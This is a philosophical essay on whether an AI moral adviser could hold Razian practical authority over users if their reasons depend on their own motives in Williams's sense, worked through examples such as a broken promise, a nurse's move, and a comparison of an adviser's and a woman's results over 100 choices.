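# Could an AI moral adviser have authority over us if our reasons depend on our own motives?

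## What Raz means by authority and Williams by internal reasons

An AI moral adviser is a computer system that people consult about what they ought to do. Suppose a woman has promised to look after her sister's children for a week in August, and an employer then offers her well-paid work for the same week. She asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to back out, and it tells her to keep her promise. She may find the answer sensible, and the promise already gave her a reason to look after the children. It is less clear whether the fact that this adviser gave the answer could bind her, so that she would be at fault for setting it aside.

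Requests of this kind are common. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its Claude models from March and April 2026 and kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users. It then used a classifier to find those in which people asked what they themselves should do, which came to about 38,000, or six per cent. These conversations covered relationships, careers, money, law and health, and presumably only some raised a moral question.

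Joseph Raz (1939–2022), a philosopher of law and politics, held that one party has legitimate authority over another when following its directives helps the other act better on reasons she already has. Bernard Williams (1929–2003), a moral philosopher, held that a person's reasons for action all depend on her own motives. If both were right, an AI adviser might have authority over one person but not over her neighbour, whose motives differ. It might have this authority even if there were no objective moral truths.

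### Raz's conditions for authority

Raz writes about practical authority, which is a right to direct what someone does, so that the directive itself gives that person a duty or a binding reason. Theoretical authority is expertise that gives others reason to believe what the expert says, without any right to direct them. A weather forecaster has only theoretical authority, so someone who ignores the forecast and gets wet has been foolish but has not disobeyed anybody. A judge who orders a witness to appear has practical authority, and the witness who stays home fails in a duty even if his evidence would have changed nothing. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on whether a superintelligent AI could legitimately take part in governing, uses the philosopher David Estlund's term "expert/boss fallacy" for confusing the two kinds of authority. The chatbot may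 well know more than the woman about how families recover from broken promises, which would give her a reason to believe it but would not settle whether it has a right to tell her what to do.

Authority also differs from power. A robber can make people hand over their wallets but has no right to them. Chatbots do not threaten anyone, but they already influence some users considerably. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, describes exchanges in which the AI told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating, substance use and careers. The users asked "am I doing the right thing", answered "you're right" and "I'll do it", and frequently adopted the AI's prescriptions as their own standards. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users worked through ethical dilemmas with a chatbot, while others questioned whether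 AI should play any role in shaping moral or religious beliefs. The compliant users treated the AI as an authority, which shows that it had power over them, but they may have been mistaken to do so.

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) asked what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, which he had first given many years earlier, is the service conception, on which authority is legitimate when it helps its subjects act on reasons they already have. Raz himself remarked that the account relies on very few ideas.

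Its core is the normal justification condition, which Raz also called the normal justification thesis. The subject must conform better to her own reasons by trying to follow the authority than by not doing so. Those reasons do not include the authority's directives. If they did, every tyrant would qualify, because obeying his orders would count as conforming to her reasons. An earlier wording, quoted in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, compared the obedient subject with one "trying to follow the reasons which apply to him directly". The 2006 wording seems to widen the comparison. If the woman would otherwise have phoned a sensible friend, the chatbot has to serve her better than the friend would, not just better than her own unaided judgement.

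Because the comparison concerns a particular person and a particular kind of matter, authority can vary with both. To adapt an example of Raz's, a government agency may have authority over most people on the safety of medicines but none over a pharmacologist who knows more about them. Likewise, the same chatbot could have authority over one user about family promises, over another only about money, and over a third about nothing. The question of whether an AI has moral authority therefore needs to specify over whom and about what.

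Raz added an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaking service might choose husbands more wisely than its clients do and still have no authority to assign them. The condition is harder to apply when a woman is deciding whether to keep a promise to her sister. The right decision matters to the sister too, so the woman's interest in making up her own mind does not obviously come first.

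Raz also sets a knowability condition, under which nobody has authority unless its subjects could find out, by reasonable inquiry, that the other conditions hold. The woman need not have made the inquiry, but she must be able to make it. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, asks whether Raz tacitly relied on a stronger "reliable belief condition", under which the subject must reliably believe that the authority meets the other conditions. A user who could have checked how well a chatbot advises people like her, but never did, satisfies Raz's condition and fails the one Kirby describes. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* interprets Raz as asking subjects to assess an authority's track record, without having to understand its reasoning, and warns that they might be unable to judge even the track record of an AI far more capable than they are.

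According to the dependence thesis, authoritative directives should rest mainly on reasons that already apply to the people subject to them. A chatbot that told the woman to take the job because its maker had a contract with the employer would violate this, even if the job was her best choice. Kirby lists dependence as a condition of legitimacy, alongside normal justification and independence. Raz's use of "should" suggests something slightly different, that dependence is a standard for how an authority ought to act, which it may sometimes fail to meet without losing its legitimacy.

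Pre-emption means that a binding directive replaces the opposing reasons the authority had to weigh, rather than being added to them. If the chatbot had authority over the woman, she could no longer weigh the fee for the August job against its answer, because the fee was one of the reasons the chatbot had to weigh.

All of these conditions refer to the subject's reasons. In Kirby's summary, they are meant to ensure that authority is the best means for the subject to conform to the reasons "that she actually has". Williams offered an answer to the separate question of which reasons those are.

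### Williams's account of reasons

Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, distinguished two interpretations of sentences of the form "A has a reason to φ", where φ stands for some action. On the first, the sentence is true only if φ-ing would serve some motive A has. On the second, it can be true even if A has no such motive. An internal reason is one a person has because sound deliberation from her own motives could lead her to it. An external reason is one that supposedly holds for her whatever her motives are. Williams thought that there were only internal reasons.

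Williams called the stock of motives from which a person deliberates her subjective motivational set, or S. Besides desires in the everyday sense, it includes dispositions to value things, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties, and projects that embody her commitments. He insisted that none of these need be selfish. The woman's S might contain affection for her sister, a dislike of letting people down, worry about an overdraft, and an ambition to get back into her old trade. All four can give her reasons. These reasons can conflict and differ in strength, so she can have a reason to take the job and a stronger one to refuse it.

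However, a motive in S does not automatically supply a reason. Williams rejected the simplest model, on which any desire gives its owner a reason to do whatever would satisfy it. He called this model "sub-Humean" because people attribute it to David Hume, whose own view was more complex. For Williams, a desire gives no reason if it exists only because of a false belief, as when the woman wants the job only because she has misread the fee. Nor does it give her a reason for a particular act if she is wrong about what the act would achieve, as when she takes the August job to get a permanent post that it cannot lead to. People can therefore believe in internal reasons they lack and miss ones they have, so an adviser can still help them.

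Deliberation links S to action. In *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, Williams (1995) held that a person has a reason to do something only if "a sound deliberative route" could take her from her existing motives to the conclusion that she should do it. The most familiar part of such a route is finding the means to an end, though Williams thought it hardly the most interesting. His 1981 paper described several others, all of which the woman with two claims on her August could use. She could look for the most convenient way to satisfy a motive. She could order her motives in time, and ask the employer whether the work can start a week later. If she cannot satisfy both, she could consider whether the promise or the money matters more to her. Williams added that this does not require her to see them as different amounts of a single commodity. She could also ask what keeping faith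 with her sister consists in, and conclude that finding and paying a sitter whom the children already love would count.

Deliberation also involves imagination. If the woman pictures the telephone call in which she tells her sister, she may find that she no longer wants the job. Deliberation can add elements to S as well as remove them, and Williams warned against treating S as fixed. He also declined to say exactly where deliberation stops. He wrote that practical reasoning is imaginative, with "no fixed boundaries" between it and inspiration or even conversion. He considered this vagueness a merit in a theory of practical reasoning, but it complicates the question of authority. The more broadly we define sound deliberation, the more reasons each person has, and the more an adviser can claim to serve reasons its user has never noticed.

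Williams's case against external reasons starts from explanation. If something is a reason for action, people must sometimes be able to act for that reason, and it must then figure in a correct explanation of what they did. An external reason is supposed to hold whether or not the person has any relevant motive, but only what motivates someone can explain her intentional action, so the external reason explains nothing by itself. Believing in it might explain the action. Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, a young man in a Henry James story whose family presses him to join an army he detests. If Owen sincerely believed that family honour was a reason to enlist, he would already be disposed to act on family honour, and an internal reason statement would be true of him. The defender of external reasons therefore has to explain how an unmoved person acquires the belief and the new motive with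 it. Moving rhetoric might produce both, but the defender wants the person to acquire them by considering the matter correctly. Williams argued that this cannot work, because if the person could reach the new motive by deliberating correctly from his present ones, the reason was internal all along, and if he could not, he has nothing to deliberate from.

The argument is influential but disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) reconstructs its standard version from two premises: a reason must be able to motivate the person whose reason it is, and motivation always needs a desire because belief alone is not enough. Opponents of internalism can deny the first premise, and many philosophers reject the second. The entry adds that Williams may have intended a different argument. Someone unconvinced by the argument can still use Raz's conditions with another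 account of what people's reasons are.

*Internalism from the ethnographic stance* (Queloz, 2024) argues that Williams's internalism describes what makes it true that someone has a reason, and was never a rule for finding reasons. So even if the woman's reasons depend on her motives, she need not deliberate about those motives, and a good chatbot need not remind her that she has a desire to be loyal. People who think "every human being deserves equal consideration" do not add "and I have a motive to that effect", which would be, in Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". Queloz compares the motivational set, S, to the eyes, which make the visual field possible but do not appear in it. Williams wrote later that the relevant element in S often just is the disposition to think "that is a reason for me" and to act on the thought. The chatbot may therefore simply say "you promised her", and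 this gives the woman an internal reason if a promise would count for her after sound deliberation.

### The two accounts joined

Raz's conditions need a supply of reasons, and Williams's thesis specifies one. Putting the second into the first gives what may be called the internalist service conception:

> **A has authority over B in domain D only if B, by trying to follow A's directives in D, conforms better to the reasons that B's own motivational set S supports than B would by not trying to follow them, and Raz's other conditions also hold.**

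Here A is the adviser, B the person advised, and D the range of questions on which A directs B. "S supports" refers to what B could reach from S by a sound deliberative route, which may differ from what B feels like doing at the moment. The woman may long to take the job even though everything she cares about, properly thought through, favours keeping the promise.

The definition combines Raz's account of authority with Williams's account of reasons, and neither author held it. Raz did not believe that reasons depend on motives. Williams's 1981 paper contains no theory of authority, but one remark in it suits the combination well. Williams observed that a person sometimes acts because she believes there is some reason for her to act, without any belief about what the reason is. His first example is someone "relying on some authority whom he trusts". He called such cases secondary, whereas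 in the basic case a person acts on a definite consideration that she takes to be a reason. Obedience is similar under Raz's dependence thesis. Directives should rest on reasons that were there already, and a subject who follows them without knowing those reasons still benefits from them.

Combining the accounts changes the independence condition as well as the first. The independence condition asks whether acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. If the importance of deciding for oneself held for everybody regardless of motive, it would give people an external reason, which internalism rules out. A consistent internalist therefore has to measure that importance by B's own S. People who care a lot about making their own choices will then be subject to authority in fewer matters than people who care little, and some readers will think this gets the value of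 independence backwards.

The reason to follow the adviser has to be internal too. The woman might have such a reason because she wants to treat her sister fairly and stay solvent, and following the adviser balances those aims more reliably than her own late-night reasoning does. That reason depends on what she already cares about and on a fact about the adviser that she could in principle check. A user with different concerns, or with better judgement, could not derive a reason to follow it in the same way.

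The definition gives only a necessary condition for authority. It can rule an adviser out, but an adviser that satisfied all of it might still be no more than an excellent source of advice.

### Realism, anti-realism and Raz's own position

The internalist service conception does not presuppose moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. To apply the definition, one needs to know what is in B's motivational set, what B could soundly conclude from it, how B would act with and without the adviser, and whether B could find these things out. The first and third are matters of psychology and prediction. The second involves a standard of sound reasoning, and a thoroughgoing sceptic might ask where that standard comes from, but it is not a moral one. If the woman cares about keeping promises, the chatbot can help her keep the right ones whether or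 not breaking promises would still be wrong if nobody cared about it.

Internalism about reasons is distinct from anti-realism, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three claims that cannot all be true. The first is that a person has a reason to do something only if it serves some desire of theirs. The second is that an act is wrong for someone only if there is a reason for them not to do it. The third is that some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever they desire. The entry uses the example of Hitler's order of genocide. If the order served his desires and frustrated none, the first two claims imply that it was not wrong for him to give it.

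One can give up the third claim and become a relativist, as Gilbert Harman did, or hold with J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce that moral claims are systematically false because they presuppose external reasons. Both are anti-realist responses. But one can also give up the second claim, as Philippa Foot did in 1972. Then the genocide was wrong whatever Hitler wanted, though he may have had no reason to refrain. A moral realist can hold this view and be an internalist about reasons. Williams's paper leaves room for it. He refused to assume that "there is a reason for A to" means the same as "A ought to", and he thought it sensible to call an unmoved person cruel or selfish. He objected to the further charge that such a person must be irrational.

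Another way to separate internalism from anti-realism is to tie reasons to the motives people would have under ideal conditions. Michael Smith proposed that all agents would arrive at the same desires, whatever they had started with, if they had full information and had resolved the conflicts among their desires. Christine Korsgaard reached a similar result from an account of what it is to be practically rational. On either view, reasons remain connected to motivation and morality still binds everyone alike. Joyce accepts Smith's account of what a reason is but denies the convergence, arguing that the desires people end up with depend on the ones they began with. If Smith is right, a sufficiently good AI adviser could in principle give everyone the same moral directives and serve everyone's reasons, whereas on Joyce's view the reach of its authority will vary with the people it advises. Williams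 is on Joyce's side here, because he had people deliberate from the motives they actually have and did not claim that they would converge.

Raz took reasons to come from value. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) assumes that "facts about the value of kinds of action constitute reasons for or against them". In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, he gives a beautiful piece of music, a canoe trip down the Colorado River and a detailed understanding of Kant's philosophy as examples of valuable things, and assumes that, with some exceptions, their value gives everyone a reason to engage with them and respect them. On this view, someone who is unmoved by music, and could not reason her way to caring about it, would still have a reason to engage with it, which Williams would deny. In *Reason, Reasons and Normativity*, Raz (2008) adds that our rational faculties recognise reasons and do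 not create them, and that a fact can be a reason only if we can respond to it by using those faculties. A person's reasons therefore depend on her capacity to reason, but her existing motives do not limit them.

His theory of authority is less committed. In *The Problem of Authority* Raz says that the conditions of legitimacy are open to different views of what is valuable, so they can be combined with Williams's view. But Raz himself would have disagreed with the combined view about coordination. In the same article, he says that one of the main services of an authority is to coordinate people who could not organise themselves, and that coordination should serve the goals people should have, which may differ from the goals they do have. Suppose the residents of a riverside town do not care that their waste poisons the water downstream, and no sound deliberation from their present motives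 could bring them to care. A Razian authority that made them stop could be serving their reasons. Under the internalist version, it could claim to serve their reasons only if stopping also furthered something they cared about, such as the price of their houses or their standing with the towns downstream.

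## The glass of petrol: an adviser who knows a person's reasons better than she does

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. Williams found it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. It is more natural to say that he has no reason to, although he thinks he has. If he does drink it, his friends can still explain his action by what he wanted and believed, and he will have acted rationally given his mistake.

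One could decide that the man has a reason to drink the petrol after all, since the explanation takes the same form whether his belief is true or false. Williams refused to, because he thought internal reasons concern people's rationality as well as the explanation of their behaviour. The reasons others can correctly ascribe to the man are the ones he could ascribe to himself after deliberating. So anyone who knows what is in the bottle knows the man's reasons better than he does, and need not question any of his aims.

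### Ignorance of facts and ignorance of oneself

Williams assembled four propositions about internal reasons. In paraphrase they are:

1. It is false that someone has an internal reason if her motivational set, S, contains no appropriate element.
2. A desire gives her no reason for an act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if she is wrong to believe that the act would help to satisfy it.
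3. She may believe she has an internal reason when she has none, and she may have one without knowing it.
4. She can discover her internal reasons by deliberating.

The man has no reason to drink the petrol, however we describe his desire. If he wants to drink what is in this bottle, he has that desire only because he mistakes the petrol for gin. If he wants gin, there is nothing wrong with the desire, but drinking from the bottle will not satisfy it.

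An adviser can help because people have reasons they do not know about, which Williams traced to two kinds of ignorance. One is ignorance of facts, though he held that an unknown fact gives a person a reason only if it bears on what she is doing in a way that is "fairly close and immediate". Otherwise we say only that she would have a reason if she knew. Williams did not settle where the boundary lies, which matters for an AI that has access to far more facts than its user. Suppose a hospital 300 miles away has just advertised a post that would suit a nurse who is not looking for work. She arguably has no reason to apply until somebody tells her. An AI that tells her has helped her, but it may have given her a new reason, whereas Raz's authorities serve reasons that their subjects already have.

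The other kind is ignorance of one's own motives. A motive that a person doesn't know she has gives her a reason for an act only if the act could answer a question she might deliberate about with that motive in mind. Unconscious motives often fail this test. A man who keeps buying watches like the one his dead father wore may be acting out of grief, which explains the purchases but gives him no reason to make them. An AI with months of his conversations might well notice the pattern, but that would not show that he had a reason to buy another watch.

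Williams also discussed someone who persistently denies any interest in his health. When we tell him that he has reason to take the medicine he needs, we may be assuming that at some level he must want to be well. Williams thought this assumption was often fair, since we can seldom know that a person really lacks such a motive. The assumption is also convenient for an adviser, who can always insist that the user wants something deep down.

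Sound deliberation distinguishes a discovered reason from an invented one. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, takes Williams's sound deliberation to be fully imaginative and valid thinking that starts from beliefs free of errors. On Finlay's reading, believing that something is a reason for you means believing that it would explain why you acted if you deliberated soundly. So an adviser who tells people their reasons is predicting what would move them, and can sometimes test the prediction by giving them the facts. The man who smells petrol, for example, will presumably put the bottle down.

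Williams counts correcting someone's facts as part of her own deliberation, but not adding a moral concern that she lacks. He justifies the difference by saying that every rational deliberator has a general interest in being correctly informed. In *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, Sobel (2001) objects that Williams gives no argument for this claim, and that even if it were true, it would show only that everyone has a reason to become informed. If all rational people wanted to look at great works of art, it would not follow that sound deliberation requires looking at them. Sobel agrees that sound deliberation requires true beliefs but thinks this requirement needs a different defence.

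He also discusses a proposal by the philosopher Connie Rosati about a person's good. Rosati held that what someone would care about under improved conditions counts only if that person would accept, on ordinary careful reflection, that those conditions are relevant to her. If the same is true of reasons, an AI could not choose its own method of correcting its users. One user might think that a night's sleep and a list of pros and cons would show her what she wants, while another might think that lists drive out everything that matters to her.

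### Deliberating with an AI

Suppose the nurse's father is getting frail, and she is wondering whether to move nearer to him. She also wants to stay in her specialism and her choir. She can use every form of deliberation that Williams allowed, and an AI could help with each.

The AI could help the nurse most in the search for means. It can quickly compare rents, shift patterns and train times in twenty towns. Williams pointed out, however, that discovering that one thing is a means to another is not itself practical reasoning. Practical reasoning involves concluding that this would be the most convenient, economical or pleasant way to get what one wants, and the rest of one's motivational set (S) controls that conclusion. Whether a forty-minute drive is convenient depends on how the nurse feels about driving in the dark, which she would have to tell the AI.

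Working out the order in which to pursue her aims also depends largely on facts. The AI could suggest that she finish her course in June, sing in the summer concert and then move, and it could warn her that her father's condition may worsen before June.

If her aims still conflict, she has to consider which of them she gives most weight, and an AI can help less with that. It can ask her questions or remind her that she once turned down a promotion because it clashed with rehearsals. But her aims may not be measurable on a common scale, so the AI cannot simply add up scores.

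The nurse can also ask what would count as achieving an end that she has so far described only vaguely. Williams's example was deciding what would make for an entertaining evening. She might ask what being a good daughter involves when her father hates fuss. An AI could produce thirty suggestions, from a weekly lunch to taking over his paperwork, but it would depend on her whether one of them struck her as what she had meant all along.

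An adviser has the most latitude, and the most opportunity to misuse it, when it appeals to a person's imagination. Williams allowed that other people's persuasion may prompt someone to imagine things in a way that changes what they want. An AI could describe a wet Tuesday in February in the new flat, with her father on the telephone for the third time that day, or it could describe a spring morning and a grateful old man. Both descriptions might be accurate but leave her with different desires, so the adviser would partly be shaping the reasons it was supposed to serve.

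Michael Smith would extend deliberation further. According to Overton (1996), who reviewed Smith's article on internal reasons, Smith thought that people could improve their desires by adding more general ones that justify and unify the specific ones. The nurse visits her father, sits with a lonely neighbour and takes extra shifts at Christmas. She might conclude that she wants nobody around her to be left alone, and this general desire might then give her reasons she did not have before. Smith expected this process to bring everyone to the same desires. Overton saw no obvious reason why it should not leave some arbitrary desires untouched, and asked why anyone should care about unifying all of them. An AI that helped unify its users' desires would be serving their reasons as Smith understood them. On Williams's view, it would do so only for users who could reach the unified set from their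 present motives.

In most of these examples, the AI provides material and the nurse completes the reasoning. She then sees the reason for herself and acts on it, so she is not obeying the AI. Likewise, a man who hears that the bottle contains petrol does not need to defer to anybody about whether to drink it.

### Asking a better self for advice

People do not always complete the reasoning, and some could not do so even with help. Philosophers have therefore tried to define a person's reasons in terms of an idealised version of her, who has the relevant information and makes no mistakes. Smith (2004), in *Ethics and the A Priori*, distinguishes two ways of doing this. On the example model, she has reason to do what her idealised self would want to do in its own ideal circumstances. On the advice model, she has reason to do what her idealised self would want her to do in her actual circumstances,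 which include her failings.

*Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) explains the difference between the example model and the advice model with a case that Smith adapted from Gary Watson. After a humiliating defeat at squash, a woman is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk across the court and shake hands. But if she walks across as she is, she won't be able to stop herself from using the racquet. The example model implies that she has reason to walk across. The advice model implies, more sensibly, that she should leave the court and calm down.

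The example model goes wrong here because of the conditional fallacy, which Robert Johnson and others have raised against internalism. The fallacy arises when we define someone's reasons by what would happen under some condition, and the condition itself changes her reasons. A person may have reason to look something up or to learn to think more clearly, but her fully informed and rational self has no reason to do either. Hyun, in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, gives the stranger case of Mrs Prideful, who would lose all her ordinary motives if she realised she was dealing with someone far more procedurally rational than herself. She would lose even the motive to eat when hungry, though she presumably still has reason to eat.

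The advice model avoids the problem by keeping the adviser and the person advised apart. Johnson argued that this separation means the model is no longer a form of internalism. In a passage that Tubert quotes, Johnson points out that the better self's wish is about what somebody else should do. The better self does not want to leave the squash court, and the angry player may not want to either. The model therefore connects her reasons with advice but not with motivation, the connection Williams cared about.

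Tubert replies that a proper adviser must hold fixed the person's capabilities and her unmotivated desires, meaning those that do not rest on other desires. A desire to take the number 5 bus usually rests on a desire to reach the beach, and it should disappear if the bus goes elsewhere. The desire to reach the beach may not rest on any other desire. The petrol drinker's wish to drink from this glass is like the wish to take the bus, so his adviser can discount it, but must work with his wish for gin. If the adviser respects these limits, the person will always already have some motive that could lead him to act on the advice.

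Sobel also prefers advice to example but draws a different conclusion. He describes a distinctive taste that people are glad to have tried once and never want to try again. Someone who has tried it would recommend it to someone who hasn't, but the consideration that makes it worth trying might never motivate either of them. Sobel calls a reason fragile if becoming fully informed destroys it. He concludes that we should give up Williams's demand that every reason be able to explain the person's action, but still hold that her reasons depend on her motives.

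An AI adviser fits the advice model better than private reflection does, because it is separate from the person it advises. It can recommend a film for its ending without giving the ending away, but the user then has to see the film without being told why. The separation also makes it important for the adviser to judge the person's abilities correctly. Williams held, in a passage Tubert quotes, that "I cannot" puts a stop to advice. If an AI wrongly judged that the squash player could not control herself, it would advise her to leave the court when she had reason to stay and shake hands.

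### How much each reason weighs

Raz's normal justification condition requires people to conform *better* to their reasons, which cannot just mean conforming to more of them. Suppose an AI finds the nurse a plan that gives her a lower rent, a shorter commute, a garden and an excellent choir, but leaves her father alone in the month after an operation. The plan satisfies four of her reasons and fails one. We would need to know roughly how much each reason weighs to say whether she would do better by following it.

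The most obvious proposal is that a reason is weightier the stronger the desire behind it and the better the act would promote that desire. Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, calls this view Proportionalism. It works well in simple cases. Ronnie loves dancing, so he has a reason to go to a party with dancing, and Bradley, who can't stand it, has a reason to stay away. Ronnie's reason would be stronger if he loved dancing more, and weaker if he had plenty of other places to dance that night.

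Schroeder's Aunt Margaret wants above all else to recreate a scene from a Martha Stewart catalogue on the surface of Mars, and to get there she would have to build a spacecraft. If Proportionalism were true, she ought, all things considered, to build it. Schroeder thinks she does have a reason to build it, but an extremely poor one. We are inclined to deny that she has any reason at all because people who say "there is a reason" normally imply that it is worth attending to. He makes the same point about eating your car, which there is a reason to do because it contains your recommended daily allowance of iron.

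Proportionalism also gives moral reasons the wrong weight. Schroeder argues that if murder is wrong, everyone has a good reason not to commit it, and everyone's reason is equally good. He thinks everyone might have some reason to act morally even if reasons are based on desires, because acting morally could do at least a little to promote almost any desire. But if the weight of that reason depended on how much acting morally promoted the desire, many people's reason would be negligible.

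Schroeder proposes instead that the weight of a reason is the weight one ought to give it in deliberation, which depends on further reasons for giving it more or less. In his example, you see Tom Grabit leave the library and pull a book from under his shirt, which is a good reason to believe he stole it. If Tom has an identical twin, you have a reason to put less weight on what you saw. If their mother says the twin is in Bangkok, you have a reason to put less weight on the twin's existence. Eventually such considerations run out. Schroeder thinks the theory does not bring in values from outside, because these further reasons can themselves depend on desires. He grants that a full analysis has to be more complicated.

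An AI may be inclined to weigh users' reasons by the strength of their desires, because users show it when they repeat themselves, use capital letters or return to the same subject at two in the morning. On Schroeder's account, the late hour may be a reason to give what they say less weight. Williams would presumably consider how much weight the person herself gives her aims after deliberating soundly, which would also discount much of what people type at night. The two accounts disagree about Aunt Margaret if her passion for Mars survives every correction of fact and every effort of imagination. An AI that talked her out of building the spacecraft would then be helping her conform to her reasons as Schroeder weighs them, but perhaps hindering her from conforming to them as Williams would weigh them.

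### One hundred choices

Suppose we can settle the weights, and the adviser does better than the user. Should she weigh its answer along with her own reasons, or let it replace them? *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) sets out what Lange calls the track-record argument for replacement, which he credits to Raz and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. On this argument, if an authority is reliably more accurate than you are, your best policy is to adopt its verdict, because weighing your own reasons as well risks lowering your accuracy towards what you would achieve alone.

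In an invented example, a woman faces 100 yes-or-no choices of equal importance. On her own, she would get 70 right. Her adviser would get 85 right, and both would be right on the same 60.

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She is right** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **She is wrong** | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They disagree in 35 cases, and the adviser is right in 25 of these. If she always follows it, she gets 85 right. If she instead weighs its answer against her own reasons each time, and overrides it in 14 of the 35 cases without knowing which ones it has wrong, she gains four right answers on average and loses ten. Her total falls to 79, which is still better than she would do alone but worse than if she always followed the adviser.

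Raz accepted this reasoning for beliefs as well as actions. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) quotes him as saying that people gain nothing from an expert's advice unless they let it replace their own judgement of the evidence.

The argument depends on her being unable to tell good overrides from bad ones. If she could recognise the ten cases in which she is right and the adviser is wrong, she would override it only in those and get 95 right, and pre-emption would serve no purpose. She would still gain if she were less discerning. If she overrode the adviser in 12 disagreements and was right in eight of them, she would get 89 right. Overriding improves her results whenever she is right in more than half of the cases she selects.

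The comparison also assumes that the choices are equally important. Suppose that her ten good overrides concern her family and count three times as much as any other choice. Then she scores 90 points (60 plus 30) by using her own judgement and 85 by following the adviser. The adviser fails Raz's condition over the whole set, even though it gives more right answers. It might still have authority over the less important choices, if she can tell in advance which those are.

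### Following an adviser or weighing its answers

Lange himself rejects replacement. He thinks an AI's output should be a contributory reason for belief, which the user adds to her other evidence. He also thinks the standard objections to pre-emption are stronger when the authority is an AI. Users who know a system is usually right may wrongly assume it has already taken their reasons into account. They may also find its errors hard to notice, because it does not hesitate or show doubt as a human expert might. And if it gives a verdict without reasons, users who drop their own reasons have none to replace them.

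The last objection applies more to a program that classifies X-rays than to a chatbot, which will give reasons whenever a user asks. Those reasons may not be what produced the answer, but the user can examine them on their merits. The objection about unnoticed considerations is more serious for a moral adviser, because a user rarely types out everything relevant to a family quarrel.

Lange's positive proposal is closer to pre-emption than the word "contributory" suggests. By default, the user defers to a system that has a well-established advantage. She withholds deference if the question falls outside the system's validated field, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider. In the example of the 100 choices, these conditions are ways of finding the ten good overrides. If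 they pick out disagreements in which she is right more than half the time, she does better by overriding in those cases than by always following the system. If she has only a general feeling that she ought to think for herself, she is again overriding at random.

Raz could accept some of this. On his account, an authority can bind people only on particular matters, so the adviser never had authority over questions outside its field. The disagreement is about reasons that the adviser was supposed to weigh and may have missed. Suppose the nurse's AI tells her to stay where she is, and she remembers that she never mentioned her father's operation. Lange would have her tell the AI about the operation and ask again, or weigh it herself, and it is hard to see what she would gain by doing anything else.

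Lange also worries that professionals who always defer will lose the skill to check the system. The same could happen to the woman with 100 choices. If years of following the adviser lowered her own score from 70 to 60, the adviser would look better by comparison, and she would probably be worse at spotting its mistakes. Lange concludes that few current AI systems easily meet his requirements. The ones he thinks come close are narrow, such as medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation.

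But his argument is about belief, and Raz's pre-emption is mainly about action. McMyler doubts that pre-emption makes sense for belief at all. Raz treated pre-emptive reasons as second-order reasons, which bear on how to treat one's other reasons, and McMyler does not see how there could be such reasons for belief. A junior doctor can carry out a consultant's instruction while still thinking it mistaken, but she cannot in the same way set aside her evidence and believe what the consultant believes. A user could therefore follow Lange in forming her opinion of an AI's answer and still have reason to act on the answer when she disagrees with it.

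If she follows the adviser's advice without knowing the reason for it, she acts because she believes there is some reason for what she is doing. This is Williams's secondary case, reliance on a trusted authority, as opposed to the basic case of acting on a definite consideration. Williams also counted as secondary the person who remembers having a reason but has forgotten what it was, and he thought reasons for belief work the same way. A man who puts down a bottle because somebody shouts "don't drink that" is in the secondary case, but being told "that's petrol" would put him in the basic one. Either warning will save him if he listens, but only the first depends on his trusting the speaker's judgement about what he should do.

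## The financial expert: does better guidance give anyone a right to be obeyed?

People often do well to rely on someone else's judgement without owing that person anything. Stephen Darwall, a moral philosopher at Yale, based an objection to Raz on this. In a 2010 example quoted in McBride's *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (2011), Darwall imagines entrusting his retirement savings to a financial expert and simply following her directives.

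Darwall has prudential reasons to provide for his old age, apart from any obligation to support himself or others. He may value making his own choices, but here that value does not outweigh the need for a decent pension. He would also do better to treat the expert's word as an order that settles the question than as one more opinion. So the expert seems to meet Raz's normal justification and independence conditions. But if Darwall ignores her and spends the money on a boat, he has been imprudent without failing in any duty to her, and she has no right to an explanation.

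Darwall distinguishes an expert who tells someone what they should do from one who is in a position to tell them *to do it*. Raz himself wrote that someone who exercises authority, as opposed to mere power, appeals to a duty to obey. If the pension case involves no such duty, meeting Raz's conditions is not enough for authority.

The internalist service conception gives only a necessary condition for authority, so the example cannot refute it. But an AI that understands its user's finances or family better than she does is in much the same position as the expert, and we need to know what else must be true for her to have a duty to obey it.

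### Reasons of the wrong kind

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. If a person would benefit from treating somebody as an authority, he has a reason to treat her as one, but this does not show that she is one. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, trace the idea to P. F. Strawson's essay on resentment. Blaming someone may be useful, perhaps because it deters others, but that does not make him guilty. Darwall makes the same point about rights. Even if John Stuart Mill was right that protecting certain supposed rights would do the most good, that would not show that anyone has them.

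Darwall's own view is that practical authority is a standing to make demands of people and hold them accountable for complying. If a man is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move, and so can a bystander, as a member of the moral community. Neither of you needs any expertise to make that demand. He thinks four things can be explained only in terms of one another: a valid demand, the authority to make it, the reason it gives and the responsibility to comply. On this view, useful guidance can't create authority unless some accountability already exists. He agrees with Raz that an authority's directives pre-empt other reasons, but thinks they do so only because its subjects are answerable for complying.

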